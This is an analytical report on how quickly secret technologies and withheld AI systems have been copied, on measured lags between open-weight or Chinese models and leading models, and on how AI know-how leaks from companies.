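A modern weapon takes far more information to describe than these discoveries, which all fit into a few pages. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that advanced weapons have become so complex that rivals can no longer copy them quickly, even with stolen plans. In 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete. German shipyards already had most of the skills needed to build one, and Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. Military aircraft, by contrast, went from hundreds of components in the 1930s to about 300,000 in the 2010s, and much of the knowledge needed to make those components work together is tacit and spread across many organisations.

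Gilli and Gilli's main modern example is China's J-20 stealth fighter. It entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22, although Chinese hackers had stolen large amounts of data on American aircraft. The first J-20s flew with Russian engines because China could not yet make good enough ones. Gilli and Gilli take this as evidence that stolen files don't replace industrial experience. But they measure success by whether China matched the American aircraft. China has since fitted its own engines and built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s, so the copy may be adequate for China's purposes.

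The machines that print the most advanced computer chips may be even harder to copy. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. They fire a laser at tiny drops of tin to make extreme ultraviolet light, then focus it with some of the most precise mirrors in the world. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but its customers didn't sell chips made this way until nearly two decades later. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell one of these machines to China.

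In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine early that year. Former ASML engineers had helped build it, partly from components of older machines. It could produce the ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

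China's prototype came 24 years after ASML's. But Reuters described a six-year national effort, so a well-funded team with experienced recruits took perhaps six years to build a first prototype. It will need several more to make the machine useful. Meanwhile, China found a partial substitute. By 2023 its largest chipmaker was making fairly advanced chips on older ASML machines by exposing each layer several times, which costs more and wastes more chips.

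### Short secrets and long ones

| Secret | First holder had it | Others had it | Gap | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from splitting uranium | March 1939 | March 1939 | days | parallel research |
| Carbon's use in reactors | spring 1940 | not in Germany by 1945 | 5 years or more | none, after a German error |
| A tested atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949, 1952, 1960, 1964 | 4 to 19 years | own research, spies, former staff |
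| A practical centrifuge | early 1950s | 1956–1959 | about 5 years | released prisoners |
| The idea of public-key encryption | 1969–1970 | 1976 | 6 to 7 years | rediscovery |
| A practical public-key method | 1973 | 1977 | 3½ years | rediscovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | about 1990 | about 16 years | rediscovery |
| Secret wartime patents | 1940–1945 | from late 1945 | up to 5 years | official release |
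| A stealth fighter like the F-22 | 2005 | 2017, with weaker engines | 12 years | theft and own research |
| A prototype extreme ultraviolet machine | 2001 | 2025 | 24 years | former staff, old parts |

How long a secret lasts seems to depend more on how many capable outsiders are working on the same problem than on how well its holder guards it. GCHQ and the NSA both guarded their secrets well, but one secret lasted much longer because academics became interested in that problem much later. Physicists in 1939 had almost no chance of hiding a result that two laboratories reached in the same month.

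For hardware, the gap depends more on how many separate skills and suppliers a copy requires. A new algorithmic insight that fits into a few sentences is more like Cocks's method than ASML's machine, and far more people now work on AI than worked on public cryptography in 1973. Training know-how spread across a large team might stay secret longer.

The table is also biased towards secrets that came out. Two of the wartime patent applications that Gross traced, both for cryptographic inventions, stayed secret until 2000.

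## How quickly withheld AI systems have been rebuilt

AI developers have several times announced a new system but withheld its weights, code or method. In the best-documented cases, outsiders built something comparable in three months to two years. Developers seldom disclose when they first had a working system, so these periods are counted from the announcement and understate each developer's actual lead.

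### GPT-2

In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper on the method but, fearing that people would use the model for spam and fake news, released only the smallest of four versions. It released the other three in stages and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, for nine months (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

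Other groups built comparable models sooner. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, which was similar to GPT-2 and the same size. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. That month, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models released a full-sized copy. Google provided the computing, which *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, valued at about $50,000. The students adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had published little about how it cleaned its training data, and the students couldn't get answers from its researchers, so they wrote their own cleaning rules. Their model still scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the text collections they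 tried.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, did much worse with at least as much hardware as OpenAI had used. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he describes about 200 hours of work, mostly in April and May 2019, on computers that Google lent him. He had to guess at details missing from the paper, such as how OpenAI changed the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) during training. He then announced that he had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI helped him test the model, and he published the results in an *Addendum*. On one standard test GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's model scored 109. These scores are probably perplexities, which measure roughly how many words a model is undecided between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. Leahy doubted that his model wrote even as well as the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already released.

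Leahy thought the faults were easy to fix, but he had missed them because his own tests were faulty too. A beginner can evidently have the paper, the hardware and working code and still not notice that the copy is bad.

Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer an option, since motivated people could rebuild GPT-2 from what OpenAI had published. Larger models were already available when OpenAI released the full model in November, and the company kept to its schedule mainly to provide a test case of a staged release. Rebuilding GPT-2 has since become cheap. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes free software that trains the smallest version from scratch at that price. By early 2026 the software's author, Andrej Karpathy, could match the full-sized GPT-2 for about $73.

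### GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. The paper gave the model's design and many of its training settings. OpenAI kept the weights private and let selected customers use the model over the internet.

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, traced how models similar to GPT-3 spread. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3, but did not announce it for another year. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself was OPT-175B, which Meta published in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3.

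The two waits differ so much because the rivals lacked different things. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and compute, but until GPT-3 they had not realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably performance would improve with size. Most other organisations couldn't afford the compute, and their next biggest problem was finding people who had trained large models before. Good public tools for large training runs also appeared only later.

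Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run of GPT-3 cost $12 million and all the computing for the project cost $49 million. Its estimates for Meta's OPT-175B are lower, at $1.7 million and $6 million, partly because Meta had newer chips. Money can also make up for missing know-how, because it pays for failed attempts. Rethink Priorities estimates that only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have replicated GPT-3 with about $2 million for computing, but that four people with two years' relevant experience between them might have managed it with $10 million. These are one researcher's rough estimates, but the trade-off between money and know-how is plausible.

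EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, set out in 2020 to rebuild GPT-3 and publish the weights. By February 2022 it had trained a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size, and it never built a full-sized one. Its members were skilled, but they had to rely on donated computing power.

### What Meta's engineers wrote down

Meta also published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, which is the best public evidence of what training know-how consists of. It runs to 114 pages, according to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*. The model was a decent copy of GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports its results on 16 standard tests without worked examples. It roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of them and did worse on three. When both models were given a few examples first, OPT fell further behind.

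Much of the trouble recorded in the log came from hardware. In two months the engineers had to stop the run at least 35 times, find the faulty machines and restart from the last saved copy of the model. They replaced more than 100 machines, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the software restarted itself at least 70 more times. Lockwood calculates that the run made progress for only 52 to 59 per cent of its duration.

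Training was also unstable. Sometimes the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, shot up when it should have been falling. The engineers would return to a copy saved before the trouble, lower the learning rate and try again. They had to choose a copy in which the internal numbers still looked normal, or the run would fail in the same way. Midway through the run they switched to a different procedure for adjusting the weights, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

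Some of the problems were ordinary mistakes. The code that splits the model across chips had a bug, and one experiment's results were worthless because a setting had never taken effect. Teague's *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022) includes notes on a talk by Susan Zhang, who helped lead the project. The team made about ten false starts in the first month. It began with settings from another project at Meta and moved towards the ones OpenAI had published for GPT-3. It settled most questions by debate because it had no time for systematic experiments. The hardest problems often could not be reproduced on smaller models, so a newcomer can't learn some parts of this work without training a large one.

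Even so, the missing know-how accounts for little of the 23 months. About 16 months passed before Zhang's core team started. The team, five engineers with about 1,000 chips, finished training in about three months, and Meta published the model about four months later. Most of the delay came from waiting for someone with enough chips to decide to make an open copy of GPT-3. Meta had trained large models before, so a less experienced company would have taken longer.

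Publishing the log turned some of this skill into explicit knowledge. *Resources* (2024), an online list of such logbooks, recommends them as one of the best ways to learn how to handle instability. Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US government laboratory, teaches supercomputer users who may never have trained a language model what it learned from its own large runs. Software also now does some of the work. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips. Only three needed much manual work, and the run made progress more than 90 per cent of the time.

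### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 easily won a competition to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind did not release the program or a full description, and at first did not say when it would. Competitors had a half-hour talk and a set of slides that included a diagram of the main components (DeepMind, 2020). According to *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a 2021 commentary, even leading experts could only make "educated guesses" from the diagram.

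Minkyung Baek, in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, began building a system similar to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. In an article carried by the Starkville Daily News, Baker said the work started from "several new high level concepts" in DeepMind's presentation. The team posted its results in June 2021 and published the system, RoseTTAFold, in July in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts RoseTTAFold's average accuracy on the competition's proteins at about 80 per cent, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold probably used about half as much compute.

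So one of the best groups in the field, which had come second in the competition, closed much of the gap with DeepMind in seven months, working from an outline of its method. DeepMind published its full method and code on the same day that Baek and colleagues published their work. Using those details, an academic consortium trained a copy called OpenFold from scratch in 2022, and it was as accurate as the original.

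DeepMind disclosed much more about AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and DNA. Its May 2024 paper described the algorithms step by step, but DeepMind withheld the code and weights and offered only a website with a daily limit. After more than a thousand scientists signed a protest letter, it promised to release the code within six months, and did so in November. By then the American start-up Chai Discovery had released Chai-1, four months after the paper. The company reported a success rate of 77 per cent on a standard test of fitting small molecules into proteins, against 76 for AlphaFold 3. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in November with Boltz-1, which companies could also use freely.

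Even with detailed instructions, rebuilding the system took more work. Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, built another version and reported that they had to correct errors in DeepMind's description and settle ambiguous steps. The OpenFold consortium, which wanted a faithful and completely open copy, had only a preview ready by October 2025, after 17 months.

### o1 and the mathematics olympiad

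OpenAI disclosed far less about o1, the first widely available reasoning model, which it announced in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to teach the model to think before answering. It showed that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

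In January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model, together with the weights of the model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it mainly for getting them right. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, described a similar method on the same day. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, against 79.2 for the full version of o1, and 71.5 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 75.7 for o1. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on a search through branching lines of reasoning, or on a second model that graded each step. DeepSeek tried both of these more complicated approaches without success.

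OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Distillation may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, since users never saw o1's full reasoning and other groups soon got DeepSeek's method to work on small models. Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had reasoning models working about two weeks after the announcement. The rumour is believable because Anthropic has similar staff and hardware.

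The four months also leave out the time OpenAI had the method to itself. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*. If that project became o1, as later reports suggest, OpenAI was about 14 months ahead of DeepSeek.

A later case followed the same timetable. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It published the proofs but not the method. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. In November DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which also solved five of the six. DeepSeek explained how it had trained one model to find gaps in proofs, then used that model to reward another for writing proofs. The official solutions had been public for four months by then, so DeepSeek's test was less strict than the original.

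An adequate substitute was available within days for anyone who only wanted the problems solved. The researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model already on sale, to write proofs and then repeatedly check and correct them. It solved the same number of problems, though at first they gave it a hint on two of them.

### What the rebuilders had to go on

| System | What outsiders had | Rebuilt as | Wait | How close |
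|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | paper, smaller versions | Grover | 3 months | same size and similar design |
| | the same, and Grover's code | OpenGPT-2 | 6 months | similar scores |
| GPT-3 (2020) | paper, use of the product | Gopher | 7 months | better |
| | the same, and later public tools | OPT-175B | 23 months | slightly worse |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | talk and slides | RoseTTAFold | 7 months | 80 per cent against 90 |
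| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | detailed paper, limited website | Chai-1 | 4 months | level on one test |
| o1 (2024) | outline, use of the product | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | about level |
| Olympiad model (2025) | outline, finished proofs | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 4 months | same number of problems |

Knowing that a system could be built seems to have helped most where a rival already had everything else it needed, as DeepMind did in 2020. To gauge the value of this knowledge, Rethink Priorities considered what would have happened if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier research on how models improve with size. It estimated that somebody else would have discovered one or the other about six months later, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. The range is wide because this is a judgment about events that didn't happen. The same study estimates that OpenAI held the GPT-3 paper back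 for about four months, which probably slowed others down.

Published detail appears to make copies better as well as faster. Researchers with only an outline of AlphaFold 2 took seven months to build a weaker copy, while those with a full description of AlphaFold 3 matched it in four. But those rebuilding AlphaFold 3 could also start from its predecessor's public code, so the detailed paper doesn't fully explain the improvement. DeepSeek matched o1 just as fast with only an outline, probably because the missing method was short and easy to test once somebody thought of it.

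As far as anyone has reported, shared staff mattered little in these cases. Susan Zhang had worked at OpenAI before she joined Meta, but on a system that played video games. Anthropic's founders included several people who had built GPT-3, so its early models are weak evidence of what outsiders could do. Access to the product was useful for comparing scores, but the RoseTTAFold and DeepSeekMath-V2 teams came close to matching the withheld systems without it.

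None of the original developers tried very hard to hide their methods. OpenAI and DeepMind wanted credit for their results, and even the most secretive announcements included a hint about the method. A developer that used a new technique internally and announced nothing would probably keep it secret longer, and the table above omits such cases. The successful rebuilders also had plenty of compute, including the students, who got theirs from Google. Epoch AI points out that a rival who learned a method instantly might still need three months to train a model with it. A group without the chips would have to wait much longer, as EleutherAI did.

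### How often machine-learning papers reproduce

People hear about successful copies more often than failed ones, so these cases may make copying look easier than it is. Some successes also stay hidden, as Gopher did for a year. Counting every attempt is a fairer test. In 2019 the machine-learning researcher Edward Raff reported that he had tried to reproduce 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code, and had succeeded with 162 (63.5 per cent).

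Raff wrote to authors about 50 of their papers. He reproduced about 85 per cent of the papers whose authors replied, but only 4 per cent of those whose authors did not. Authors who reply may also write clearer papers, but the difference is so large that their answers probably helped, as a phone call did for the laser builders in Collins's study.

Odd Erik Gundersen and colleagues have since tried to reproduce a smaller set of 30 highly cited AI studies. They dropped eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware. Of the remaining 22, they reproduced six fully and five partly. They at least partly reproduced 86 per cent of the studies that shared both code and data, and 33 per cent of those that shared only data. Withholding code seems to stop many attempts at reproduction, although the sample is small, and researchers who share their code may be more careful in other ways.

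Raff and Gundersen's team had limited time for each paper, so some of their failed attempts might have succeeded with more time. In a later paper, Raff accounted for this by analysing how long each of his attempts took and treating the ones he gave up on as unfinished.

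## How many months other developers trail the leading AI models

A list of rebuilt systems mostly leaves out the ones that nobody managed to rebuild. Several organisations avoid this problem by measuring how far one whole group of models trails another. Some compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. Others compare Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons largely overlap, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American models are closed. In 2026, these organisations measured lags of about three to eight months.

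### From test scores to months

To measure a lag, researchers first place the models on a common scale. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks (standard tests), because each benchmark is useful only for comparing models from a particular period. Early models fail a hard new test almost completely. Once the leaders score close to 100 per cent on an old test, followers appear to catch up, however fast the leaders are improving at other things.

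One solution comes from the statistics of school exams. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models as students and test items as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θ_i and each question *j* a difficulty δ_j. The chance that the model gets the question right is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. A computer then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts the capabilities into points, on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a given task. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has 999, so Opus should solve about three quarters of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

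The second step is to find when a leading model first reached the follower's score. On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the leaders' and followers' lines, and the score gap is the vertical distance.

A lag measured this way is the time since the leading developers were at the level the followers have reached now. But people who want to contain a capability need to know how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' current level. The two periods are the same only if both groups advance at the same steady pace.

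### The main measurements

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded down to 3, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured the gap on its own index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The gap sometimes closed completely. In the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

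Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, which it describes as slightly larger than before. The two studies are weak evidence that the gap widened, because four months is well inside the earlier study's interval and the studies calculated their averages differently.

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and about the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest lag was the time a Chinese model took to pass GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The average is twice the 3.5-month lag for open-weight models, probably because Epoch AI used a stricter definition of catching up for Chinese models and because the open-weight model that closed the gap in 2024 was American.

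In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. It judged the model similar to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

Three more studies looked only at cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute gives this second result less weight because it has only a few such simulations. The gap had narrowed from the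 6 to 10 months the institute measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

This narrowing may not last. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had recorded, and the institute cautions that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match them. In July the two governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was stronger than GLM-5.2. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The governments did not convert this result into a lag in months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached the estimate in its title by applying a cyber version of Epoch AI's index to the newer GLM-5.3.

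The newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counted how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A week earlier, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and pointed to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months is the top of that range, so it doesn't show that the typical lag has grown that long.

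| Measured by | Date | Followers | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | open-weight models since 2023 | general | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | about the end of 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | general | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | open-weight models in 2026 | general | 4 (6 by a stricter rule) |
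| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | 3 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | general | 6 |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a narrower result from September 2026, in which open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

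### How eight points became four months

For early 2026, Epoch AI reports an average score gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months. These figures seem inconsistent at first, because Epoch AI also estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point rise takes about seven months.

The method explains most of the difference. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and measures the lag from the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test this, it resamples the test results many times and recalculates every score. If the open-weight model beats the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these samples, it counts as having caught up. A model can therefore count as having caught up with a leader that probably has a higher score.

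On 28 May 2026, the last day of the study, the best open-weight model on the index was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, and the overall leader was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4. No leading model had scored much above 150 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5 points, on 18 November 2025. If a follower must outscore a leader to count as caught up, Kimi K2.6's score would have kept it level with the leaders until that day, so its lag was a little over six months.

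The lag would be less than four months if the resampling could not clearly separate Kimi K2.6 from GPT-5.2 Pro, the leader from December, which scored 154.2. The last date on which the leaders were not significantly better than Kimi K2.6 would then move to 5 February 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models. Such a tie is plausible because scores on the index are uncertain by several points in either direction.

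Epoch AI reports that requiring a higher score would raise its estimate of the average lag from four months to six, which accounts for two of the three missing months. The third is probably because the best score rises in jumps. Gemini 3 Pro raised it by about 3 points in a day, so part of the 8-point gap opened at once.

The estimated lag also depends on the starting date. Kimi K2.6 had narrowly overtaken GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025. Counting from that date puts Kimi K2.6 almost ten months behind on 28 May, based on the same scores. CAISI counts from a release date when it compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5, which may be one reason its estimate is longer. However, CAISI also finds a gap of roughly eight months between trend lines fitted to American and Chinese models.

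An outsider can take much longer than the average lag to match a particular model. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and by about the end of that year no Chinese model had passed its score. On the later version of the index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

### Why private tests give longer lags

DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's eight months came from a set of nine tests, two of which were held out, meaning that developers couldn't have trained on the questions. These were its results, as percentages of tasks solved:

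| Test | Held out | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | no | 96 to 97 | 92 to 95 |
| FrontierScience | no | 74 | 72 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | no | 90 | 91 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | no | 74 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | no | 32 | 46 |
| PortBench (software) | yes | 44 | 60 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | yes | 46 | 63 |

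DeepSeek's model did slightly better than Opus on four of the seven public tests but was 16 and 17 points behind on the two held-out ones. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and thinks their developers may try harder to raise public scores. Training a model on questions like those in a well-known test can raise its score on that test without improving its other work as much. Developers also choose which results to publish. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but it was well behind on cyber tasks in the joint government test.

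Training for public tests can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's model was also 14 points behind on the cyber test, which CAISI built from challenges on an existing public platform. The three tests with large gaps all measure skills other than textbook science and mathematics, and closed developers may be further ahead in those skills.

CAISI's method is also open to criticism. It gives five subject areas equal weight. Cyber and abstract reasoning have one test each, so each of those tests counts for a fifth of the total, while three mathematics tests share another fifth. The three tests on which DeepSeek's model did worst therefore make up about half of the result. CAISI also estimated the model's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. Finally, a single overall score doesn't show that the model was level with the leaders in mathematics but far behind them in abstract reasoning.

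In CAISI's defence, it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. Every model found the mathematics tests so easy that the scores barely differed, so giving those tests more weight would not have improved the measurement. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model itself and checked its setup by reproducing one of the developer's published scores. UK AISI took less care to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

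CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead, so measurements by others are a useful check. Epoch AI's stricter rule gives a gap of six months for general ability, close to CAISI's eight. The best open-weight models probably trailed by five to eight months in the first half of 2026. There is less evidence for the end of the year, but Raschka's figure of 93 days suggests that the lag may have shortened.

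### How much of the lag comes from secrecy

A seven-month lag may reflect the leaders' far greater compute as well as their secrecy. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. A follower that needs both chips and a secret method has to wait for whichever comes later. If the chips come later, the follower would be just as far behind even if the leader had published the method on the first day.

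The leading American companies also keep secrets from one another, and comparing them is useful because they all have plenty of compute. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored 155.9 and 155.3 on Epoch AI's index. Two weeks later, Google released one that scored 156.6. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February.

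So secrecy does not seem to keep companies with similar resources months apart for long. This suggests that much of the open-weight developers' lag comes from having less compute. The comparison is imperfect, because knowledge also spreads between the American companies when they hire each other's staff.

The lag understates how long followers would take on their own, because they borrow from the leaders, for example by distillation.

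Release dates can distort the lag in either direction, and they leave out unreleased models. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* gives an example from the spring of 2026. Kimi K2.6 came out in April and scored slightly higher on one public index than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so the gap looked like less than two months. But Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February, and Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. The comment estimates the true gap at about six months. Both developers' internal dates are partly guesses, but the release dates fairly clearly understate the gap. If leading developers start to keep their best models for internal use, the measured lag could shrink while the real one grows.

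A measured lag can still set a rough limit on how long secrecy has delayed followers. Once a follower really matches a leader's older model, it must have adequate substitutes for whatever methods that model needed. Secrecy as the leaders practiced it therefore delayed the best followers by no more than the lag plus the time the leaders had the methods before release. This limit doesn't show how long any particular method stayed secret, because the follower may have found a different one. It also doesn't apply to less capable followers, who may wait much longer.

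### What would happen if the leaders slowed down

Some people in the United States support pacing, which means that the leading companies would deliberately slow down to leave more time for safety and security work. Opponents point to the lag and say that China would catch up in a few months. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, posted on 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer reply that the useful question is what the gap would be if the American companies slowed down.

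They divide the capabilities of Chinese models into two parts. One comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models in research. If the leaders slowed down, some of the second part would too, because a follower can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet.

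How long a follower would take to catch up depends heavily on how much of its progress relies on new American models. In an invented example, a follower has been gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and is 8 points behind when the leaders stop completely. If all its progress is homegrown, it catches up in about seven months. If half depends on new American models, it gains only 7 points a year and needs about 14 months. It would probably need even longer, because it would have less left to copy as it got closer. Nobody has measured this split, and it can't be inferred from the lag alone, since a follower could be seven months behind whether it copies everything or nothing.

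Tighter secrecy might remove much of what other developers borrow from the leaders without affecting what they develop themselves, so its effect also depends on how much of their progress is borrowed, which nobody knows.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the current lag matters less than either side assumes. In Parrack's view, the American advantage is about nine times as much compute rather than a few months of research, and a slowdown would leave that advantage in place. Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail, including China pooling its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls breaking down during the slowdown. In either case, a follower could catch up faster than its past record suggests.

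## How AI know-how leaves the companies that hold it

Nobody has measured how much followers borrow from the leading AI companies, but the ways they can do it are fairly well known. Know-how can leave through stolen documents, careless conversations, researchers who change jobs, published papers, and the answers a model gives to paying customers. Better security reduces theft and careless talk, and a company can stop publishing, but competitors can buy its model's answers as long as it sells them.

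### What worried the security experts

In May 2025 RAND held a workshop in San Francisco for its study of algorithmic insights. Twenty experts in AI and security contributed, half in person. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways an attacker might obtain an insight, and the experts judged how feasible each would be for attackers of different strengths.

The experts worried most about leaks through people. Spies can recruit employees, but employees also accidentally reveal information in casual conversation or conference talks. The experts thought even an amateur could exploit some leaks, including those through former staff, because these leaks depend on the company's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill.

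A compact idea is harder to guard than a model's weights, partly because it is so much smaller. Helen Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, put the weights of a leading model at several terabytes in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She noted that an algorithmic secret often fits into a few sentences. A few sentences take up perhaps 500 bytes, so the weights are billions of times larger. A company can keep the weights on a few guarded servers and watch for unusually large transfers, but it has no comparable way to notice a sentence leaving.

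Staff also share ideas in everyday messages. In 2023, according to Toner, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Hackers can also steal data from suppliers, as they did in April 2026 when they took four terabytes from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American AI companies.

RAND's study describes five levels of security, each meant for a stronger attacker:

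| Level | Attacker to stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an amateur with a few days and $1,000 | basic computer security |
| 2 | one professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | staff training; sensitive research goes only to teams that need it |
| 3 | ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | formal secrecy labels; monitoring of staff |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's help | isolated networks; limits on travel and remote work |
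| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, $1 billion and a state's help | government-style vetting; isolated buildings |

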